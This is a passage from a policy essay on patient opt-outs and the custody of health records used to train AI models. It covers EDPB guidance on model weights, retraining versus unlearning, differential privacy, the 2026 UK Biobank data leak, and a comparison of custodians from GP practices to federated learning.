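Data protection rights apply to a model's weights only if the weights are personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that personal information may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if the weights look nothing like the original records. The board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person whose data went in. Showing only that the average patient is safe therefore does not meet this test, and the results from Knolle and colleagues suggest that some patients may not be safe.

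The EDPB allows regulators to treat a public model differently from one that only an organisation's staff can use, since fewer people can attack the internal model. It also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. The opinion does not analyse the special rules for health data, so it leaves part of the question open for models like Foresight.

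The British position is similar but less detailed. In *Debunking data protection myths about AI*, written for the ICO, Ignatidou (2025) says that some models contain personal data in a form that can identify people, and welcomes the EDPB's opinion. According to Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025), the ICO expects developers to build people's rights into their models but does not tell them how, and it accepts that nobody has yet shown unlearning to be feasible in practice. The campaign group Privacy International argues in *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* that regulators should not permit models that cannot uphold people's rights. In June 2026 the ICO was still working on a statutory code on AI, according to *ICO Artificial Intelligence* by the compliance firm GDPRLocal.

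If a model is anonymous, Janet has no data protection right over it. If it is not anonymous, her right to object still has the limits described earlier, particularly for research in the public interest. The EDPB's opinion covers what should happen to models that were trained unlawfully, but a developer may have used Janet's record lawfully before she objected.

Opt-out schemes don't fill this gap. The European Health Data Space applies an opt-out only to new permits, and England's national opt-out does not recall data already released. Neither rule requires anyone to change an existing model. A developer could also take an old model that learned from Janet's record and continue training it on a new dataset that leaves her out. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the passages a model had memorised survived further training on a new task. Those passages came from published medical texts,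 not patient records, but the result suggests that further training can't be relied on to remove what a model learned from her record. To keep Janet out of future models, an opt-out would have to cover the model that developers start from as well as the new data.

### If Janet opts out a year after training

Suppose a university team trains a model in January 2027 to predict kidney failure, using the hospital records of 200,000 people with diabetes, including Janet. In January 2028 she opts out. Later data releases that the opt-out covers will exclude her record, but what happens to the model depends on the remedy.

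| Remedy | What changes in the model | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All of her influence |
| Output filter | Users no longer see certain outputs | The same weights |
| Retraining | A new model replaces it, trained without her | Any copies of the old model still in use |
| Approximate unlearning | The weights move towards those of a model trained without her | Possibly some trace, which is hard to rule out |
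| Differential privacy, chosen in 2027 | Nothing further | Her influence, limited from the start |
| Weights kept in a secure environment | Nothing, but few people can query it | All of her influence, in copies the custodian controls |

Everyone in this training data has diabetes, so a successful membership test would reveal Janet's diagnosis. Suppose a stranger thinks there is a 10% chance that she was included. If the team used differential privacy with an ε of 1 for each patient, an attack could raise that estimate to 23% at most. With an ε of 8, the limit would be 99.7%. Without differential privacy, there is no guaranteed limit, although an attack would probably fail if she is a typical patient.

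If the team retrains every January, Janet's objection takes effect almost immediately, while someone who opts out in February waits 11 months. Removing one patient in 200,000 would hardly affect anyone else's predictions, but it would still matter to Janet if she objects to what the model is for. Stronger privacy protection would not have helped James, who was upset that his data was used to train a system for scoring people's looks. Only retraining without his data and withdrawing the old model would meet an objection like his, and even that could not undo a year of use.

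A custodian could reasonably promise to control access to the model's weights, limit each patient's influence on the model where accuracy allows, and retrain on a published schedule. It should not promise to use unlearning to remove a patient's influence from an existing model until it can show that this works for the patients whose data is easiest to detect in it.

### What patients need to know before training

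If an objection affects only future models, patients have to be able to refuse before training begins. Ignatidou writes that developers should give people clear information in advance, ample time to object and a simple way to do it. Telling patients that they can opt out "at any time" would be misleading, because an opt-out made after training would apply to the database but not to the trained model.

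A notice to Janet would need to give the date when training starts and explain that a later objection will not remove her record's influence from that model. It should describe what the model is for, who will be able to use it, whether the weights might leave the secure environment, and whether developers may build other models on it. If retraining is scheduled, the notice should give the next date. It should also warn people with rare conditions or long medical histories that they may be easier to detect than most.

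A closing date would also meet one of Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent, provided patients receive and understand the notice. It would probably increase opt-outs too, as the deadline did in June 2021. If a custodian left the date out for that reason, patients would discover the deadline only after they had missed it.

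## Who should hold the records: custodianship models compared

A notice that gives patients a training date is only as reliable as the custodian of their records. The custodian has to keep refusers' records out of the training file, decide whether the finished model may leave its control, and act when a researcher breaks the rules. For the university team that wants to predict kidney failure from records like Janet Ross's, the custodian could be her GP practice, a national body, the operator of a secure data environment, a cooperative, a company or her hospital.

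### GP practices

England has more than 6,000 GP practices, and each controls its own patients' records. The partners in each practice use data sharing agreements to set who may use the data and for what. A team training a model could in theory approach every practice. More often, a practice that wants to support research signs up once to a collection such as the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a government research database whose own reviewers approve each study. The practice then rarely sees a plan for training a model, and few practices could assess one.

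This scattered control has still had some effect, as GPs' representatives got Foresight paused after the programme's own board had let it go ahead. However, practices depend on a few software suppliers. Ali points out that EMIS, whose system most practices use, now belongs to an American private equity firm, and that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from US companies even if the servers are in Britain. Whether the Act reaches a British company with an American owner would depend on who actually controls the data.

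Ali also reports a claim by the health charity Medact that some local care boards have told analysts to load GP data onto Palantir's platform without practices' explicit consent, relying on vague wording in existing agreements. If so, GPs can lose control of records without a change in the law.

### National access bodies

Since 2020 a Finnish state authority called Findata has decided who may use health records held by many different organisations. It gathers and links the data for each approved project. Researchers work on the data in a secure environment and may take out only anonymous results. Finnish law generally gives product developers only aggregate statistics, so a company that wants to train a model on individual records has to qualify as doing scientific research. Patients can object under general data protection law, with the same limits that right has elsewhere. Access was slow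 in Findata's early years, and researchers complained about long waits and high charges.

The access bodies that the European Health Data Space (EHDS) requires will work in a similar way. They must normally decide on an application within three months, but can extend this by another three. Users will be able to take only non-personal data out of the secure environment, so a model whose weights count as personal data would have to stay inside. Access bodies will be able to revoke a permit, exclude a user for up to five years and impose fines, but none will use these powers before 2029.

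England's version is the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), which the government announced in 2025 with £600 million of funding. NHS England's *Health Data Research Service* describes it as a single secure gateway for researchers, who can currently spend months getting approval for hospital data and then months more for other data. Andrew Morris, the director of HDR UK, which is separate from HDRS, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in April 2026 that the UK has thousands of controllers of health data and that access has "gone backwards considerably since the pandemic" (transcript, *Innovation in the NHS*, 2026).

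During the pandemic, emergency notices had encouraged all these controllers to share data for a common purpose. Morris said researchers were able to show within eight weeks that a single vaccine dose cut hospital admissions by 85%, which changed national policy. This is a good example of what fast access can do, but Morris is not neutral, because Foresight came out of his institute's programme. His scorecard for HDRS is sensible and includes the time from application to access, the number of projects that combine datasets, measurable benefit to patients, and whether controllers choose to join. He hoped to see success within 12 to 18 months.

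HDRS is still under construction, so it has little performance to measure yet. Its *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced £7.2 million for eleven projects in December, including one that will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' other records. Researchers will analyse the data in secure environments. Nesta's *HDRS digital ecosystem analysis* lists uneven research environments and slow access processes among the gaps HDRS has to close. According to medConfidential, HDRS has funding for only five years, which is shorter than the life of many trained models.

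It is also unclear what an opt-out will mean for HDRS. The campaign group medConfidential argues in *HDRUK as England plus 3* (2025) that patients can object because the service does not plan to supply data for direct care. That doesn't follow under current policy, because England's opt-out also doesn't cover anonymous data or disclosures required by law. The group is right that, for a UK-wide service, the other three nations would also need an equivalent of England's opt-out.

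### Secure data environments and the Five Safes

Most of these plans rely on secure data environments, whose operators commonly follow a set of principles called the Five Safes. Applied to the kidney failure team, they would require:

- Safe data. The operator removes names and other direct identifiers before the team sees the records.
- Safe projects. A panel agrees that predicting kidney failure is a proper use of them.
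- Safe people. Each researcher has training and signs up to the rules.
- Safe settings. The team works on the operator's system and cannot copy records from it.
- Safe outputs. A checker inspects everything the team wants to take away.

Output checking works well for tables. Suppose a hospital publishes a table showing 41 women in their fifties with diabetes and kidney failure. Janet opts out, and the next table shows 40. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows she opted out between the two tables can work out that her kidneys have failed. Rounding both figures to the nearest five would hide the difference, and checkers are trained to look for such cases.

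Models can be hard to check for patient data. A checker can read a simple one in a minute, such as the formula doctors use to estimate the risk of kidney failure from a patient's age, sex and two test results. But nobody can read a neural network with millions of weights, so the checker would have to rely on memorisation tests, which can miss the few patients whose data is most exposed.

medConfidential would settle the matter by letting out only findings. Researchers could build and test a model inside the environment, then publish what they learned from it, such as which patients do better on a drug. This would protect patients and make researchers explain themselves. But the value of some models lies in combining hundreds of small clues that no short finding can express, so the rule suits research better than it suits products.

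NHS England says in *Collaborating for the future of health data* that its secure environments have supported over 500 studies. That shows researchers will use them, but not how many unsafe outputs the checkers caught or missed. Some regional environments at least let patients see which projects use the data. The one for south-west England publishes a register of data uses. South West SDE's *Funding awarded for three national health data transformation projects* (2026) describes a plan to link scans to patients' records so that software can help surgeons prepare for operations.

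### Wales and OpenSAFELY

The SAIL Databank at Swansea University has held coded records of the Welsh population since 2007. An NHS body replaces identifiers with codes before the university receives the clinical data, so no single organisation sees both the identifiers and the clinical data at that stage. A panel that includes members of the public reviews each project, researchers work remotely, and staff check the results before release. GP practices choose whether to contribute, and most do. Patients can ask their practice to leave them out. SAIL is probably the best British evidence that this kind of research environment can last, although Wales is small and national controversy has rarely drawn patients' attention to the databank.

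Researchers in Oxford and London set up OpenSAFELY in 2020. It leaves the GP records of most people in England with the companies that already store them for practices. A researcher writes an analysis using made-up data, the system runs it on the real records, and the researcher receives only checked results. According to OpenSAFELY's *National data opt outs*, researchers have no direct access to the data. The query tool has instructions for each project on whether to include patients who have opted out nationally. The file that records these permissions is public, along with every change to it.

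OpenSAFELY comes closer than any other model to letting outsiders check that a custodian honours refusals, though few patients will read a code repository. It is less suited to AI than to statistics, because training a large model usually involves examining errors in individual records, which OpenSAFELY is designed to prevent.

Control of health records can shift to national bodies even when the records stay where they are. Under NHS England's *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service pilot*, the GP records haven't moved, but NHS England and the health secretary are joint controllers of the data that the pilot service uses, which means they decide what to do with it.

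### What went wrong at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health data on 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. They gave explicit consent for researchers around the world, including companies, to use their data, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. UK Biobank meets the usual standards of consent far better than the NHS does, but it had two serious failures as custodian of the data in 2026.

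In March, Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026) reported that researchers had sometimes posted participants' pseudonymised data online by mistake. One dataset had hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. On 14 April an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site, and the charity found three such listings. The minister Ian Murray told MPs that at least one seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*).

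The fullest account is UK Biobank (2026), a report by the charity's own oversight committee. In two of the three cases, hospitals admitted that someone not registered on their project had got in through a colleague's account. The sellers had apparently altered participants' records and exported them as if they were research results. The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but nobody checked what researchers labelled as results. The charity believes nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and could verify little of this independently.

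UK Biobank had adopted the Five Safes, but for most of its history, "safe settings" meant a signed contract that required researchers to protect the data on their own computers, and "safe outputs" meant reviewing their publications. It let around 1,500 institutions download data before August 2024, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it. A volunteer who withdraws today cannot know whether those copies still exist. It is therefore hard to judge a custodian by the framework it has adopted without knowing what each "safe" means in practice.

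The committee also sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt an AI model trained on participants' data to reproduce those data, and it wants an urgent review. The tests on models trained on coded hospital records found only weak memorisation, but UK Biobank's data are richer.

NHS England insisted in 2025 that GP data stay off the platform until it had output checks. When the government approved the use of volunteers' GP records in February 2026, NHS England took on legal liability for them, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). The 2025 condition protected those records from the theft in April, because they were not yet on the platform.

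#### How the charity and its volunteers responded

The charity banned the institutions involved, reported itself to the ICO and closed the platform to everyone. The ICO is also looking into whether an outsider committed a crime. The charity wrote to about 425,000 volunteers, but posted its last letters 23 days after the tip-off, and many people had already heard about it from the news. The committee found that this delay upset them more than anything else.

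By 22 May, 276 volunteers had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed their request, about one in every 2,700 of those contacted. Telling people individually about bad news evidently doesn't always make them leave in large numbers. But only about one in twenty people invited to join UK Biobank had accepted, and volunteers so committed to research are a poor guide to what NHS patients would do.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre praised the review as comprehensive, while medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* calls it "neither comprehensive nor forensic". The reviewers were unusually frank about the undeleted copies, but they were not independent of the charity. All five already sat on its committees, one as chair of the committee that approves access, and their secretary was the charity's top lawyer, whom they also interviewed. They did hire an outside risk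 expert, who noted that the charity's own monitoring had failed to spot the listings.

Fixing the platform has been slow. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) sets out a plan to reopen in phases from September, with no downloads at first, manual checks later in the year and automated checks by early 2027. Researchers were still asking for news in mid-September, and the University of Manchester's meeting notice, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), refers to a staged reopening. The committee's report estimates that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Tighter custody would have cost less if it had been built in from the start, though it would still have needed funding.

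### Trusts and cooperatives

Patients could also choose their own custodian by joining a data trust, whose trustees would have a legal duty to manage members' data in the members' interests. If there were several trusts, a patient could join one that allowed university research but refused commercial AI, a preference that England's opt-outs cannot record. A British pilot in 2022 explored whether people who had opted out of the 2021 GP data scheme might share their data through a trust instead. But lawyers disagree about whether a trust can hold rights over data, and no data trust of this kind yet runs a national collection of health records.

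MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, gives people accounts for storing their health data and lets them decide whether to release it to each project. Members vote on how the cooperative is run, and any surplus goes back into its work. Its projects have included a study of pollen allergy with several thousand users.

MIDATA meets the strict view of consent better than any other custodian here, because it uses people's data only if they have actively agreed. Its weakness is scale. Fewer than a quarter of patients signed the consent form that a Swiss hospital posted to them, and joining a cooperative takes more effort than that. People who do join are unlikely to resemble the population. Once a project has trained a model and taken it away, a cooperative has no more power over it than any other custodian, and would need a contract to limit later uses.

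### Commercial networks

In a commercial network, hospitals decide whether to join and the company runs everything else. Patients have no vote in TriNetX or Epic's Cosmos, two such networks. TriNetX, whose data Sanofi used, gives hospitals research software and opportunities to take part in drug trials, and earns money from drug companies that use the network. Hospitals that contribute to Cosmos can use the pooled records for their own research.

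These networks have the best record of operating at scale, and their customers get working models from them. There is less public evidence on how the companies check those models before release or respond to misuse, because contracts govern both.

Hospitals can also misjudge what their data is worth. From 2018 several English hospital trusts supplied coded records to Sensyne Health, a British company, in return for shares and a promise of royalties, which seemed to give the NHS a portion of the profits. By early 2022 the company was in financial trouble and the shares had lost nearly all their value. A fixed fee or a discount on the finished product would have offered less chance of a large gain, but would not have depended on the company's share price.

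### Federated learning

A federated learning project trains its model in rounds:

1. A coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and sends back the changed weights.
3. The coordinator averages the weights, giving hospitals with more patients a greater say.
4. The hospitals receive the averaged model and repeat the process, often many times.

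For example, suppose one hospital with 8,000 patients sets a particular weight at 0.50, and another with 2,000 sets it at 0.80. The average, in proportion to patient numbers, is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56.

Federated learning works in practice. EXAM, a project published in 2021, used data from 20 hospitals and other institutions on several continents to train a model that predicts how much oxygen COVID-19 patients will need. The model outperformed those that individual sites trained alone. However, most federated projects so far have been research exercises, and someone still has to persuade each hospital to join and make its data match everyone else's.

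Federated learning keeps records in each hospital, so there is no central database to steal, and any hospital can leave the project. It does not settle whether the project should exist. James objected to helping train a system for scoring people's looks even though his data never left the hospital. His opt-out might protect him less than it would with a central custodian. England's national opt-out restricts the disclosure of confidential information, and a hospital that sends out only model weights may disclose none, so the opt-out might never apply.

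The weights can also carry information about patients. In laboratory tests, researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates that sites send back, though encryption that shows the coordinator only the combined result makes this harder. Because no developer can look at all the records, mistakes and gaps in one hospital's data may also go unnoticed. Hatherley and colleagues argue that this adds another source of opacity to models that are already hard to explain.

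### The models side by side

| Custodian | Who decides | How patients object or see uses | Who approves training | Who checks the weights | Who profits | If someone breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP practices (established) | Practice partners | Type 1 opt-out. Few can see uses | The practice, or reviewers at a database it joins | Rarely the practice | Mostly the users | The practice stops sharing. The ICO can act |
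| National body (Findata in use, EHDS from 2029, HDRS under construction) | The body, under rules set by law or ministers | EHDS opt-out and public list. Finns must give reasons. HDRS unsettled | The body, by permit | The body or its secure environment | Users, who pay fees | Lost permits, bans and fines under the EHDS |
| Secure environment (SAIL and OpenSAFELY, established) | Data controllers and a review panel | Opt-out through the GP. Public project lists | The panel, for a named project | Output checkers | Depends on the project | Loss of access |
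| UK Biobank (established, partly closed) | The charity | Withdrawal at any time. Project summaries online | The charity | Nobody before 2026. Checks on the way | Researchers, including companies | Bans. The ICO can act |
| Cooperative (MIDATA, small) or trust (proposal) | Members or trustees | Members choose each project, or choose a trust | Members who release data, after ethics review | Depends on the contract | Surplus reinvested at MIDATA | Data withheld from then on |
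| Commercial network (established) | Hospitals join, the company runs it | No general right in the US | The company, under contract | The company or its customer | The company and its customers | Mostly contract claims |
| Federated learning (mainly research projects) | Each hospital | Depends on the hospital. Opt-outs may not apply | Each hospital | The coordinator, if anyone | Depends on the contract | A hospital leaves, but the model keeps what it learned |

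Federated learning is a technique, not a custodian, so it can be combined with any of the other models. The custodians are weakest in the column on model weights. Every established custodian has a procedure for deciding who may see records, but only the secure environments routinely inspect what leaves, and they use methods designed for statistical tables rather than model weights.

### Whether ministers should take over from GPs

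England is moving control of GP records towards central government. The Health Data Research Service (HDRS) will be directly accountable to ministers, according to a recruitment notice from Green Park, and Ali expects the single patient record to also shift control that way.

There is a good case for a single national controller of GP records. Having thousands of separate controllers slows research, and patients' choices currently depend on which practice they use. Practice partners are legally liable for decisions they have little time or expertise to make. MPs can also question a minister in public, as they did over who could see data on the NHS's new platform, but they could not question 6,000 practices in the same way.

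The case against making a minister the custodian is that ministers have a stake in the uses they would be judging. In the HDRS announcement, James Frith, the minister for health innovation, calls health data "one of our nation's great renewable resources". Someone who sees records that way has a reason to approve uses of them. Ministers can also change the purpose after patients have given their information. The health secretary did this in 2026 with the pandemic GP data, though only for participants who had consented. According to medConfidential's *The Biobank Direction* (2025), officials told GPs they need not do anything, although GPs would still have to inform their patients. Under an agreement that came into force in 2017, the NHS's national data body gave the Home Office patients' addresses to help trace people for immigration enforcement, which no individual practice could have done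 for the whole country. The government sharply restricted this sharing in 2018 after protests from MPs and doctors.

England could combine the strengths of GPs, who are better placed to stop bad uses of health records, with those of a national body, which is better placed to run good ones. Parliament could do this by fixing the permitted purposes in law, so that a minister could not widen them by direction, and by giving GPs' representatives a formal power to pause a project while someone independent reviewed it. In the case of Foresight, those representatives could only complain and hope that NHS England would listen.

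### Whether good custody can replace a choice

Some supporters of reuse think patients mainly want their data to be safe and useful, and that a custodian who ensured both would hardly need to offer an opt-out. Citizens' juries partly support this view, since jurors usually care more about safeguards and public benefit than about individual control. Morris told the Lords committee that deliberation shows a more stable social licence than polls suggest. Few patients have time to judge research projects, and a competent panel can do it for them.

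UK Biobank is the strongest evidence that custody of health records matters more than individual choice about their use. Its volunteers had given explicit consent, received information that NHS patients never get, and could withdraw at any time, yet strangers still put their records up for sale. Checking outputs before they left the custodian's system would have protected the volunteers better than asking for their consent a second time.

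A custodian that never leaked data would satisfy patients who opt out for fear of exposure. Just over half of the Germans who had refused an electronic record gave data protection and security as the decisive reason, so even perfect security might not persuade the rest. People like James object to being made to take part, and only letting them opt out would address that objection.

An opt-out may also hold custodians accountable. In 2021, ministers promised a secure environment and the deletion of objectors' data only after more than a million people had opted out. But it takes a very large number of opt-outs to make a government act. At UK Biobank, 158 people left, and the platform closed because a minister requested it.

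Good custody is no substitute for letting people refuse, but it can reduce the number who feel they need to. If trust in the custodian keeps objections rare, the state can honour every one in full with little loss to everyone else.

HDRS could test this. medConfidential's *HDRS could be good* (2026) urges the service not to process data on anyone who has opted out of research, which current policy would not require for anonymous data. The rule would exclude the records of about 5.6% of people in England, a tolerable loss for most studies, and would bring the opt-out into line with what most patients probably think it means. medConfidential also wants every project to appear in the NHS App, so that people could see what they were refusing.

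The group's stated position is to use the data of people who want it used and leave out anyone who doesn't. This doesn't cover patients who have never thought about the question, who are probably the majority. They are unlikely to open the list of projects or find the opt-out, so any protection they have must come from the custodian.
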